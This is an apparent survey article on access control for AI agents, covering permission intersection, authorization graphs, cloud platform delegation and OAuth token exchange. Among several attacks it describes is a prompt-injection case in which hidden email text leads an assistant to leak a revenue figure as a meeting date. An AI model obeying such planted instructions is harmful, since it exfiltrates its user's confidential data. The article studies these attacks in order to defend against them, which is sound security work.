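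A policy language such as XACML can help the company express its choice. XACML has separate categories for the party that starts a request, a party through which the request passes, and the computer that the request comes from. Alice fits the first category and the agent fits the second. It is unclear whether the third refers to Alice's laptop or the agent's server, because OASIS defines it as "the computer that initiated the access request".

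OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) is a draft successor to XACML 3.0, and OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) specifies its XML format. In the ACAL draft, a request may involve several subjects acting in different capacities. One of its example rules allows access during business hours from a terminal on business premises. An agent makes both the time and location conditions ambiguous. For example, Alice might assign a task at 4 p.m. that the agent finishes at midnight.

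### Relationships

Ibrahim and Li treat delegation to an agent as one more link in the graph. They build on OpenFGA, an open-source system modeled on Google's Zanzibar. OpenFGA lets administrators attach conditions to links.

Ibrahim and Li's authorization graph adds agents, sessions and work areas to a company's existing graph of users and resources. A session is a running instance of an agent. A work area is a part of the organization, such as a department or a project, and can contain smaller work areas. Ibrahim and Li call a work area a "scope", although that word also means a limit written in an access token.

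To let the invoice agent write to the ledger for Alice, the graph would need these links:

- Alice may write to the ledger.
- Alice delegates to the invoice agent until 6 p.m.
- The agent has a session in the accounts area.
- The ledger belongs to the accounts area.

When the invoice agent tries to write to the ledger, the system computes two sets of agents. One contains every agent with a session in the ledger's work area or in a larger area that includes it. The other contains every agent to which a person with write access to the ledger has delegated, directly or through other agents. The invoice agent is in both sets, so it can write. At 6 p.m., the delegation expires and the agent drops out of the second set. An administrator can end its access sooner by removing its session from the accounts area, which takes the agent out of the first set.

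Ibrahim and Li call a permission that they extend from people to agents in this way a lifted permission. For a permission r on a resource o, such as writing to the ledger, the formula is:

**may do r to o = original(r, o) ∪ (in area(o) ∩ delegated(r, o))**

Here original(r, o) is the set of principals that had the permission before the company added agents. The rest of the formula is the intersection of the two sets of agents. The union combines the people who may act and the agents that may act into one list. No single principal gains permissions from both, so the union doesn't create a confused deputy.

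The original policy and the added links must meet six conditions for the proofs to apply:

- The new types and links don't reuse names from the original policy.
- Every chain of delegation starts with a person.
- That person has the permission under the original policy.
- No agent is already a principal in the original policy.
- The definitions of permissions aren't circular.
- If agents inherit a permission from a parent folder, people inherit it too.

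The fourth condition matters for companies that already run automated services. If the original policy lets a service account read payroll and someone turns that account into an agent, the agent can read payroll without anyone delegating access to it. The sixth condition deals with exceptions inside folders. Suppose Alice can open the finance folder, but the company has blocked her from its salaries subfolder. If agents inherited permissions from parent folders but people did not, her agent could open the salary files.

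Ibrahim and Li prove that adding agents in this way changes nothing for the existing principals. They also prove that if an agent has a lifted permission on a resource, then all of the following are true:

- Some person has that permission under the original policy.
- A chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a suitable work area.

An agent can't get the permission from the original policy, because the fourth condition excludes agents, so the permission must be in the intersection. This guarantees that the person and the chain exist, through the delegated set, and that the session exists, through the other set. If administrators change the links so that no such person remains, the agent fails its next check.

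These proofs assume that the links in the graph are accurate, and they cover only requests that pass through an enforcement point. They also establish less than the intersection rule requires when several people share an agent. Suppose Priya, who runs payroll, also delegates to the invoice agent, and payroll belongs to the accounts area. The agent can then read payroll. If Alice asks it to, the system checks the agent's permission but not Alice's. The agent can therefore read payroll for Alice through Priya's delegation, which makes it a confused deputy. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that some authorized person delegated to the agent.

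Ibrahim and Li describe each session as running under a specific delegation, but in their published schema a session links only to its agent. A company could fix this by giving the agent a separate identity for each user, or by also checking the current user's permission on every request.

The schema's delegation link doesn't name a permission either. If the company has lifted both reading and writing, an agent Alice delegates to can read whatever she can read in the work area and write wherever she can write. The work area limits where the agent can act but doesn't limit which of her permissions it can use there. Ibrahim and Li's example includes an agent that may read documents but not change a code repository. To enforce this, the company would have to add a condition to the link or define separate kinds of delegation.

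### The cost of relationship checks

Following more links takes more time, and agents make the graph change constantly as sessions start and end. Ibrahim and Li measured the effect on performance with artificial data modeled on Google Drive and Slack. They created eight Drive scenarios, with 20 to 1,000 users, and five Slack scenarios, with 50 to 1,200 users. Each scenario had a version without agents and a version that added agents, sessions, work areas and delegations to the same users and resources. Each delegation went from a user to an agent and then through up to two more agents.

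The test ran 1,000 operations on each version, on one computer with 16 GB of memory. The version without agents handled only permission checks. In the version with agents, 20% of the operations instead added a delegation and a new session to the graph.

| Scenario | Links without agents | Links with agents | Median check with agents | Increase in median | Increase in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
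| Smallest Drive | 120 | 150 | 2.2 ms | 10% | 10% |
| Largest Drive | 766,600 | 786,300 | 6.8 ms | 30% | 120% |
| Smallest Slack | 90 | 120 | 2.0 ms | 0% | 1% |
| Largest Slack | 373,300 | 386,700 | 4.5 ms | 22% | 116% |

The median check stayed below 7 milliseconds, and the median update below 10. Ibrahim and Li conclude that the method is practical, which seems right for a system of this size. But the mean time more than doubled in the largest scenarios, so a minority of checks must have become much slower. An agent that makes hundreds of calls in a row will encounter some of those slow checks, so the mean is a better guide to its total delay than the median.

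Part of the increase may come from the updates, since the version without agents had none. The comparison is still reasonable for a company deciding whether to add agents, because a real system would have to process those updates too. The experiment measured only speed and memory. Ibrahim and Li checked a few decisions for correctness by hand but did not test whether the system would stop a manipulated agent.

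### Permissions at different levels of detail

The user's rights and the agent's ceiling often describe permissions at different levels of detail. An agent's token might have a "read files" scope that covers all 10,000 files on a company drive, while Alice has permission to read 40 individual files on it. If the system expands the scope into permissions for individual files, the intersection is Alice's 40 permissions.

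An enforcement point that checks only the type of operation can't make this calculation, because it can establish that both principals may read files but not which files. If it then lets the agent fetch files with a service account, Alice can reach all 10,000. Comparing the permissions as text repeats the mistake of comparing role names, because "read files" doesn't match any of Alice's 40 entries and she can reach none.

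The calculation is simpler when resources form a hierarchy. Two permissions for the same operation then either cover separate resources, or one includes the other and their intersection is the narrower one. If the agent may read the whole drive and Alice may read only one folder, the agent can read only that folder for her. *AC4A* (2026) arranges resources this way and defines permissions over them instead of over tool calls, so the same permission can limit both an agent that calls a calendar's programming interface and one that operates its web page. The paper tests the method on applications such as Outlook Calendar and Expedia, but leaves open which permissions an agent should have.

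Restrictions can also lose precision as they pass between systems. Wei and Xiong describe a policy that lets an agent send one particular summary to one person. The system that issues the credential reduces this to permission to send mail, and the mail service then checks only that the credential is valid. Although every component checks something, none enforces the original restriction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly argues that a capability covering a whole email service still gives an agent too much access.

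Zhou and Zhang note that the Model Context Protocol and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, standardize only coarse scopes. A gateway in front of a service can use these scopes to reject obviously unsuitable requests, but the service that holds the resource usually has to make the final check, because it has the information about which file the agent is requesting and who may read it.

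### Checking rights at the moment of each call

U and A both change over time, so a complete formula includes the time of the call, t:

**effective(t) = U(t) ∩ A(t)**

In the late-write example, the agent tries to make its entry five minutes after Alice loses the right. A system that computed the intersection only once, when the agent started work, would allow the entry. A system that stores each result for ten minutes might also allow it. A system that stores results for only one minute, or checks again on every call, would refuse it.

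The system should also read both sets as they stand at the same moment. Suppose that at 9:00 Alice can write to the ledger but the agent cannot. At 9:30 an administrator removes Alice's right, and at 10:00 another administrator adds ledger writes to the agent's ceiling. Alice's rights and the agent's ceiling never include ledger writes at the same time, so the agent should not be able to write for her. But if a system combines a stored copy of Alice's rights from 9:00 with the agent's new ceiling, it will allow the write.

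XACML has a similar requirement within a single decision. Once the decision point has tested an attribute, it must use the same value for the rest of that decision, even if the underlying data changes. The current time also stays fixed. This prevents a decision from mixing old and new values of one attribute, but each new call needs a new decision.

An agent's task may last for hours, so permissions can easily change while it runs. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists this among the problems that Zanzibar and similar systems don't address by themselves. It also objects that these systems were designed for people, not agents that make a series of access decisions on their own. Ibrahim and Li's design handles such changes by consulting the current graph on every request. They contrast this with an access token, whose contents stay the same once issued, even if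 the user's rights or circumstances change.

Speed is a weak reason to avoid fresh checks at the scale Ibrahim and Li tested. At 7 milliseconds each, 200 checks take 1.4 seconds, much less than a language model needs to plan and write 200 calls. Larger systems, or ones that must contact several distant services for each decision, may have to store some results. An agent could then keep using a right its user has lost until the stored result expires.

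Even a fresh permission check can apply to the wrong object if the resource changes before the operation runs. A file name that pointed to an invoice during the check might point to a contract a moment later. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the actual object before deciding whether to allow access, then confirms that the operation reaches that object.

Delayed actions need another check when they take effect. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's details change or someone withdraws approval for it. A check made when the agent wrote the message wouldn't catch either change. Retries are also a problem, because an agent that receives no confirmation of a payment may send it again, and both attempts could pass if the system checks each one separately.

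Some models of access control therefore require authorization to continue for as long as the principal uses the resource. Wei and Xiong trace this idea to usage control, an extension of attribute-based control in which a decision can change during use. For example, a system could stop the invoice agent's long export of ledger records when Alice loses access. It could not take back the records the agent had already read, a limit of removing read access that Wei and Xiong note.

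## How cloud platforms apply the rule and where they depart from it

Most companies rely on the platforms that hold their email, files and source code to combine a user's permissions with an agent's, rather than writing their own code to do it. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the code-hosting service GitHub all document a form of intersection. All three also have modes or exceptions in which the user's rights or the agent's ceiling stops applying, and an administrator could easily miss some of them.

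### Microsoft's delegated permissions

An organization that uses Microsoft's cloud keeps its accounts in a directory called Entra ID, and its applications reach mail, files and user profiles through an interface called Microsoft Graph. In delegated access, an application acts for a signed-in user, and Microsoft requires the application and the user to be authorized separately. The application needs a delegated permission, which an administrator or sometimes the user grants. The user needs their own right to the resource, for example through an administrative role or because a colleague shared a file with them.

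Microsoft's developer guide *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines the "effective permission" as the intersection of the user's permissions and the application's.

The permission User.ReadWrite.All covers reading and changing every user's profile, creating and deleting users, and resetting passwords. If Alice's company grants it to an agent that manages staff accounts, the agent still can't delete a colleague's account for Alice, because she is a regular user and can't delete it herself. When an administrator uses the agent, it can delete accounts because the administrator can. Microsoft therefore advises companies to evaluate such an application assuming an administrator may use it. This matters more for an agent than for an ordinary program, because an agent may follow a hidden instruction to delete accounts, which would fail in Alice's session but could succeed in an administrator's.

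Microsoft sometimes sets stricter limits for applications than for people. Any employee can look up a colleague's full profile in Outlook and follow the reporting chain. An application can do the same only if an administrator grants it the User.Read.All permission, because an attacker who obtained the whole hierarchy could send each person fake emails that appear to come from their manager. For agents, Microsoft also blocks some high-risk permissions. The directory rejects any request for them, and no administrator can grant them.

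### Access without a user

In app-only access, an application acts under its own identity and authority with no user signed in, so there is no U to intersect with A.

The same permission name can appear in both modes. Files.Read.All lets the invoice agent read the files that Alice can open if it is a delegated permission, but every file in the organization if it is an application permission. An administrator has to approve the application permission, but could easily approve the wrong kind by looking only at the name.

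Administrators can limit app-only access to email to certain mailboxes, such as those of Canadian users, with a feature described in Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*. However, the system takes the union of these limited permissions and any that the application has in Entra ID. If the invoice agent already has permission in Entra ID to read all mail, a new permission for the accounts department's mailboxes doesn't restrict its access unless the administrator also removes the broader permission.

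Microsoft provides a command for testing an application's access, but it leaves out permissions granted in Entra ID, so it can report that a mailbox is out of scope when the agent can read it. The command also bypasses the cached results that the live system uses, which take between 30 minutes and 2 hours to update. After an administrator withdraws a permission, the test could therefore show that access has ended while a busy agent continues reading mail.

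Microsoft distinguishes assistive agents, which use delegated permissions, from autonomous agents, which use their own identity. An agent may also have its own user account, with a mailbox and a calendar, for systems that accept only users. The agent then looks like a user in an access review, which can confuse reviewers. Alice's rights don't limit what the agent does through that account, even if she gave it the task.

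### How AWS intersects policies

AWS also uses intersections, but they combine policies that apply to one identity instead of combining a user's rights with an agent's. That identity may be a user or a role, which a person or program takes on for a temporary session. AWS has three main types of policy for it:

- An identity-based policy grants permissions to the user or role.
- A permissions boundary sets the most that identity-based policies can grant, and grants nothing itself.
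- A session policy narrows a single session.

If all three are present, and leaving other policy types aside, the result is:

**effective = identity policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy**

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary allows only actions on storage, monitoring and virtual servers. Her identity-based policy allows her only to create new users. The two allow no actions in common, so Shirley can't do anything.

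A company can use these policies to build the intersection rule for a user and an agent. Suppose Alice has an AWS user account, and the company's software uses it to request a temporary session for the invoice agent. The software attaches a session policy containing the agent's ceiling. According to AWS's *Permissions for GetFederationToken*, the session gets the intersection of the user's policies and the session policy, which is U ∩ A. The company has to arrange this itself. If its software instead starts a session of a role and omits the session policy, the agent can do everything the role and its boundary both allow.

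### The exception for resource policies

AWS applies both deny-overrides and default deny. It calls a matching deny rule an explicit deny, and the lack of any allow rule an implicit deny. For example, a boundary or session policy with no rule covering payroll implicitly denies access to it.

A resource-based policy can allow access despite an implicit deny. The owner attaches it to a resource, such as a storage folder, and lists who may use it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that AWS normally takes the union of a resource-based policy and an identity-based one, so permission from either is enough. If the resource-based policy names certain kinds of principal in the same AWS account, an implicit deny in a boundary or session policy doesn't block access either.

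AWS (2025) specifies which principals this exception covers:

| What the resource policy names | Does an implicit deny in a boundary stop access? | Does an implicit deny in a session policy stop access? |
|---|---|---|
| An AWS user who makes the request directly | No | Not applicable |
| A session of a role | No | No |
| A federated session, such as one the agent starts from Alice's account | No | No |
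| A role | Yes | Yes |
| The user whose account started a federated session | Yes, for requests from that session | Yes, for requests from that session |
| Everyone, with a condition (aws:PrincipalArn) that selects the requester | No | No |

The difference between a role and its session is easy to overlook, but it can change what an agent can access. Suppose the invoice agent runs as a session named "alice" of the role InvoiceBot, with a session policy that allows only the ledger. If the resource policy on the contracts folder grants read access to the role, the session policy still prevents the agent from reading contracts. But the agent can read them if the resource policy grants access directly to the session, InvoiceBot/alice. The person who wrote the session policy may not know that the resource policy exists.

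AWS gives the example of a user, Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a folder of logs and doesn't mention Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys. If a resource policy allows Nikhil to write to the logs, he still can't, because of the explicit deny. But if a resource policy allows him to read a secret, he can.

This exception is defensible because whoever wrote the resource policy named that exact user or session, so the access was presumably deliberate. AWS also defines a boundary only as a limit on what identity-based policies can grant. But a security team that sets a boundary for an agent probably expects it to limit all of the agent's access. To get that, the team should explicitly deny whatever the agent must never reach. It can also use service control policies, which apply to all principals in an account. AWS checks these before resource policies and refuses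 any request they don't allow.

A boundary also doesn't limit the users that its holder creates. In another AWS example, an administrator, María, lets Zhang create users but gives him no access to stored files. AWS refuses to create a user unless Zhang attaches the company boundary that María requires. But that boundary allows access to stored files, so Zhang can create a user who can open files that he can't. AWS concludes that María is effectively trusting Zhang with the files. An agent that can create users and issue their access keys needs the same level of trust.

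### GitHub Apps

A GitHub App is an integration that an organization installs to work with its code repositories. An agent that reviews code or fixes bugs can run as a GitHub App. The app can act for a user or as itself, and GitHub issues a different kind of token in each case.

A user access token has only the permissions that both the user and the app have. In GitHub's example, the app can access repositories A and B and the user can access B and C, so the token works only for B. If the app can write to B but the user can only read it, the token can only read it.

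The app's developer can narrow the token further by requesting access to a single repository. But GitHub ignores this setting if the app or the user can't access that repository. A developer who enters the wrong repository ID could get a token for the full intersection of the app's and user's access instead of an error.

GitHub makes a small exception for public resources. An app acting for a user can read them even if it has no permissions, which is the default for new apps. This does little harm because anyone can read them, but an auditor who compares the app's permissions with its activity will find reads that those permissions don't cover.

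A GitHub installation token lets the app act as itself. According to a copy of GitHub's documentation hosted by DagsHub, the token covers the repositories selected for the installation, with the permissions the app's creator chose. A user's rights do not limit the token, so the agent's own software has to check whether the employee it is working for may open a repository.

GitHub recommends installation tokens when activity should appear under the app's name instead of a user's. This is sensible for a job that the app does on its own, but if a developer switches from user access tokens only to get clearer records, the user's permissions no longer limit what the app can do.

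### Agents that run on a schedule

Suppose the company wants the invoice agent to run at 2 a.m., when nobody is signed in. The intersection rule requires a user, so the company has to either choose a user whose rights the agent will use or let the agent use its own.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, originally used the rights of the person who built the agent. A trigger starts the agent when, for example, someone creates a file or a set time has passed. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* warns that triggers use the builder's credentials, which may let other people reach the builder's data through the agent. If Priya, who runs payroll, builds such an agent and shares it with Alice, Alice may be able to get payroll data from it. The system still intersects a person's rights with the agent's, but it uses Priya's rights instead of Alice's.

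By default, an agent's tools can use either the builder's credentials or the user's. Administrators can block the builder's credentials, so that every tool uses the rights of the person using the agent. Microsoft notes that agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail under this restriction, because each tool call needs a user to sign in. Microsoft planned to release a feature in September 2026 that detects when builders overshare their credentials.

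A newer option avoids the choice between oversharing and failure. A Microsoft notice republished by itelio announced a public preview, from July 30, 2026, of triggers that use the end user's credentials in the background. Alice and Priya could share one agent that would run separately for each of them with her own rights. But existing triggers work as before, so a company's older agents may still be using their builders' rights.

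Background access can also stop unexpectedly. If Alice changes her password, for example, Entra ID may require her to sign in again before it issues a new token. An agent that depends on her credentials would then miss its 2 a.m. run.

South describes an agent that spends days or weeks preparing for a new employee, arranging equipment, accounts and benefits. The agent needs a lasting identity of its own, linked to the authority someone delegated to it, and a way to ask a manager about exceptions such as an unusually large signing bonus. An attacker who took over this identity could use it for just as long. South argues that the company would need to be able to remove the agent from every connected system at once, because canceling one token wouldn't be enough.

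The best choice depends on whose job the agent is doing. Processing invoices every night is the company's job, so the agent should have its own identity with narrow permissions. If it used Alice's rights, the job would stop when she left the accounts department, or continue with whatever rights her new position gave her. Sorting Alice's email is her job, so an agent that does it should lose access when she does.

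### Agents that answer several people

When an agent answers its current user in a shared channel, other people see the answer. South gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The CFO can see salaries, but most of the channel's members can't. If the agent uses the CFO's permissions, it may post salaries for everyone to read. South notes that agents have no standard method to work out which permissions all the members share.

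Under the requester's rule, the agent may read whatever the person asking can read, up to its own ceiling:

**readable = U(requester) ∩ A**

Under the recipients' rule, it may read only what everyone who will see the answer can read:

**readable = U(1) ∩ U(2) ∩ … ∩ U(n) ∩ A**

Here 1 to n are all the people who will see the answer, including the requester. Suppose a channel contains Priya, Alice and a temporary worker. Priya can open 200 documents, Alice can open 120 of those, and the temporary worker can open 15 of Alice's 120. The agent's ceiling covers all 200. Under the requester's rule, an answer to Priya can draw on all 200 documents, including 185 that the temporary worker can't open. Under the recipients' rule, it can draw on only 15. If somebody adds an outside guest who can't open any of the documents, the agent can't use any of them either.

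The recipients' rule should apply only to what the agent reads for its answer. If Alice asks the agent in the channel to enter an invoice, she and the agent need permission to write to the ledger, but the temporary worker should not need it.

The recipients' rule can also reveal who lacks access. If the agent stops discussing salaries when a new member joins, everyone can guess why. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents with several users, addresses this through the wording of refusals. Software outside the model decides who may see a resource, and the model plans a polite response for each person and is instructed not to hint at who else has access. This works for separate replies but doesn't help much in a channel where everyone reads the same message.

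### How Microsoft Teams handles shared answers

Microsoft uses a mixture of the two rules in Teams, its workplace chat service. Companies can add agents that answer questions from documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams* describes the steps:

1. The agent finds an answer using the permissions of the person who asked.
2. If some members can't access the material behind the answer, the agent doesn't post it automatically.
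3. The person who asked sees a private preview and decides whether to share the answer.
4. If they share it, the message names them as the person who asked, reviewed and shared it.

These agents do not answer in chats that include guests from outside the company. Microsoft uses a similar preview for its Copilot assistant in group chats and describes the feature as a public preview.

This is a good compromise for ordinary questions. People share information from restricted documents every day, and a manager may have good reason to tell a team one figure from a file the team can't open. The preview also records who made the decision. But the reviewer has to recognize sensitive information in the answer, which isn't always possible.

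The Channel Agent in Teams writes reports and summaries from the contents of a channel. Office 365 IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) explains that every channel member can see its responses. As long as the agent uses only the channel's contents, it doesn't need to compare anyone's permissions, because the members can already read everything it uses.

### Checking every participant's access

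*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes an attack that human review can miss. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and includes hidden text telling her assistant to look up Project X's revenue, in millions, and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and suggests meeting on May 7. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

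Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters can't reliably prevent this. A filter on incoming email may miss the hidden text, and a filter on outgoing email would find only an ordinary date. They propose checking the permissions of everyone involved before any retrieved content reaches the model. Bob can't read the revenue figure, so the model never receives it and can't encode it. If Bob copies Charlie into the email, Charlie needs access as well. In a shared document, the system has to check everyone who can read the document.

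There is an exception for consent. If Alice reviews drafts before sending them, the assistant may ask her for permission to use restricted content. If the assistant sends messages without review, it must leave that content out.

A Teams preview would tell Alice that the answer used restricted sources, which is more warning than she gets in the attack. But she would still be judging a finished answer, and a suggestion to meet on May 7 looks harmless. She would be more likely to notice a problem if the assistant asked her, before drafting, whether it could use Project X's revenue in a message to Bob.

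Bhatt and colleagues say their approach provably protects confidentiality, but the guarantee depends on correct access lists and a complete list of recipients. They leave lists that change or contain mistakes to future work. Someone who joins a channel next week may be able to read this week's answers, which the system checked only against the earlier members' permissions. They also don't measure how much useful material the rule would remove from answers.

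### Models trained on restricted documents

Companies sometimes fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own documents. The model may then repeat or paraphrase those documents to anyone who uses it, and checking permissions when it answers comes too late. Bhatt and colleagues propose giving such a model only to people who can access every document in its training data.

Training a model on more documents can therefore reduce the number of people allowed to use it. A model trained only on documents that everyone can read is safe for the whole company to use but may contain little valuable information. If the model is trained on every document, there may be no one who is allowed to use it.

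Their method starts with each distinct access list in the company. It collects all the documents that everyone on the list can read, then adds any other people who can read all of those documents. It discards groups that are too small, scores each remaining group by multiplying the number of people by the number of documents, and chooses the group with the highest score. For example, 200 people who can all read the same 20 documents score 4,000, while 10 people who can all read the same 100 documents score 1,000. The method would choose the first group, although the company might care more about the 100 documents. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important users or documents in future versions. Microsoft offers an initial version of the method in Copilot Tuning, its fine-tuning product.

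The recipients' rule is the safer default for anything an agent posts automatically in a shared channel. The rule can make answers less useful, but the agent can often avoid this by answering the requester privately with her full rights and letting her decide what to tell the others. A private reply doesn't help with email to outsiders or with fine-tuned models, where the company has to accept either less useful answers or some risk of disclosure.

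### The platforms compared

In the table, "the user" is the person the agent is working for, and "loses access" means an administrator or owner removes that person's right to a resource.

| Platform and mode | What the system combines | Main exceptions | What happens when the user loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, delegated | The user's rights ∩ the application's delegated permissions | Copilot Studio agents may use the builder's rights instead of the user's | The application can no longer use the resource for that user |
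| Microsoft, app-only | The application's permissions alone; for email, the union of permissions from Entra ID and Exchange | No user's rights apply | Nothing changes |
| AWS | Identity policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy | Resource policies that name a user, a role session or a federated session, or that allow everyone subject to a condition on the requester | Access ends if the agent's session depends on the user's policy, unless a resource policy grants it separately |
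| GitHub, user access token | The user's permissions and repositories ∩ the app's | The app can read public resources without a permission | The token can't exceed the user's access, so it loses the resource too |
| GitHub, installation token | The app's permissions, for the repositories selected at installation | No user's rights apply | Nothing changes; the app stays installed even if the person who installed it leaves |
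| SharePoint agents in Teams | The requester's rights, followed by a check of the other members' access | The requester can approve an answer based on material that others can't open | The agent can't use the resource in new answers to that person |

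## Passing delegated authority through tokens and chains of agents

An agent's request often passes through several services, sometimes run by different companies, before it reaches a resource. The last service may have no information about the agent and no previous contact with the user. It relies on an access token, usually one that follows OAuth. OAuth is a family of standards that lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password.

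### From Alice's consent to the ledger

Suppose Alice's invoice agent reaches the ledger through a tool server, which offers agents operations such as "add a ledger entry". An authorization server signs users in and issues tokens. The harness, the code that runs the agent and calls tools for it, handles the tokens. Steps 1 to 5 below follow the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), and the last two steps show one way the tool server can reach the ledger.

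1. The harness calls the tool server without a token. The tool server refuses, and its reply leads the harness to the authorization server and lists the scope the call needs. A scope is a named limit on the kinds of operation a token permits, such as "ledger.write".
2. The harness opens the authorization server's page in Alice's browser and specifies the scope and the tool server it wants to use.
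3. Alice signs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends a temporary code back through her browser.
4. The harness trades the code for an access token. It must also present a secret it created before step 2, so somebody who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The harness sends the token with every call. The tool server checks that the token is valid, names this server as its intended recipient, and includes the right scope.
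6. The tool server gets a different token for the ledger.
7. The ledger checks that token and Alice's own rights before making the entry.

Alice's approval in step 3 doesn't prove that she can write to the ledger. She can approve the scope "ledger.write" without having that permission, just as she could sign a form letting a colleague use a room she has no key to. The components therefore have to share the work of computing the intersection:

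| Step | Component | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing the agent's token | Authorization server | Whether the requested scopes fit the agent's ceiling and Alice's approval |
| Receiving the agent's call | Tool server | Whether the operation fits the token's scopes |
| Issuing the ledger token | Authorization server | Whether the new scopes fit the old ones and the tool server's own ceiling |
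| Making the entry | Ledger | Whether Alice may write to this ledger now |

In this arrangement, the authorization server applies A and the ledger applies U. If the ledger's developers assume that a valid token is enough to authorize a request, nobody checks U, and Alice can do anything the agent's ceiling allows.

Scopes also tend to accumulate. If the agent later needs to send email, the tool server rejects the call and lists the missing scope. The harness then asks Alice to approve a new token, which under the Model Context Protocol should include both the old scopes and the new one. This avoids repeated approvals, but by the end of a long task the token may cover everything the agent has needed.

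The protocol makes all of this optional. It also specifies that tool servers communicating directly with the harness on the same machine should take credentials from their environment instead. Such a server may get a broad credential that no authorization server has narrowed for the agent.

### Exchanging one token for another

The tool server can get its ledger token through *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard by Jones and colleagues also known as RFC 8693. It sends the authorization server the token it received, which identifies Alice as the subject, and a second token that identifies itself as the actor. It also specifies the ledger as the target. The authorization server might return a token with these contents:

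```json
{
  "aud": "ledger",
  "exp": 1796637600,
  "scope": "ledger.write",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "accounts-tool-server",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The "aud" (audience) field names the service that should accept the token. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 10:00 UTC on December 7, 2026. The "sub" field identifies Alice, the person the request is made for. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, the tool server, and the inner one identifies the previous actor, the invoice agent.

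The actor token is optional in the request. If the tool server leaves it out, the exchange can only produce an impersonation token, which identifies only Alice, so the record of who acted could be lost. To control who can act for Alice, the authorization server can include a "may_act" field in her token that names an eligible actor, and check that field before an exchange.

Jones and colleagues require the ledger to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the ledger must not use the name "invoice-agent" to look up the agent's ceiling. The ceiling affects this decision only if the authorization server has already applied it to the scope. The standard allows a narrower scope after an exchange but doesn't require one.

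A single request can also cover more than the developer intended, because every listed scope applies to every listed service. A tool server that needs to write to the ledger and read contracts might request "read" and "write" for both services. The resulting token could also let it change contracts. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

### Why a tool server must not forward its token

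The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the tool server from sending the agent's token straight to the ledger, although this would be simpler. A tool server must reject tokens meant for other services, and if it calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server.

Suppose Alice has given a travel service a token with the scope "write" so that it can change her bookings. An attacker breaks into the travel service, steals the token and sends it to the accounts tool server with a request to add a false ledger entry. If the tool server forwards the token without checking the token's audience, the ledger may accept the entry because the request comes from a trusted tool server.

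The tool server is a confused deputy here because it combines the attacker's request with authority that Alice granted for something else and with the ledger's trust in the tool server. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the receiving service may treat the token as already validated when nobody has validated it. Forwarding the token also makes the records less reliable, because the ledger's log may show a different source from the tool server that sent the request, and the tool server may be unable to tell its clients apart.

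The same guidance describes a confused deputy attack that exploits a user's earlier consent. A tool server may use one fixed identity for all its clients at an outside service, such as a document store. After Alice approves access once, the document store leaves a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker registers a new client with the tool server and sends Alice a link. When she clicks it, the document store finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the tool server sends an authorization code to the attacker. The attacker can exchange the code for a token and reach Alice's documents. To prevent this, the tool server must ask Alice to approve each client separately before contacting the document store.

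*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) reports that the July 2026 revision of the protocol turned lessons from failures like these into firm requirements. But a separate token solves only the forwarding problem. The tool server could follow the rule and still call the ledger with a broad service account, and the ledger would then check the server's rights instead of Alice's.

### Delegation signed by the user

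In ordinary OAuth, the ledger relies on the authorization server's word that Alice approved the agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user sign the delegation herself. Alice signs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is, and registers her agent there. The agent can then present three tokens:

- **User token.** The identity provider signs this token, which identifies Alice in the same way as an ordinary login.
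- **Agent token.** This identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **Delegation token.** Alice signs this token to authorize the agent. It refers to the other two and can include limits, an expiry time and a place to check whether she has withdrawn it.

The agent token is useful for more than access control. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that reads patient records but can't process video. If the token includes this limitation, a medical portal could ask a person to review a recorded assessment instead of letting the agent make a diagnosis without it.

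The signature shows that Alice granted a permission, but not that she held that permission herself or understood what she signed. A service still needs to check her rights, so the delegation token adds another limit on the agent and doesn't replace U.

South and colleagues address that problem by having a language model translate her instructions into formal rules for her to review. She might write that the agent can use a project's folders but not its financial ones, and the model would list the folders in each group. They prefer to restrict which resources the agent can use instead of which tasks it can do, because a system can list folders exactly, while "draft a financial report" could involve almost any operation. They leave testing the translation's reliability to future work. Users who are asked to review rules often could also start approving them without reading them.

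### The AIMS draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth and many other internet standards, is preparing guidance on agent identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) that combines existing standards. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and by September 2026 a working-group document called draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced the July 6 version. The new document is still a draft.

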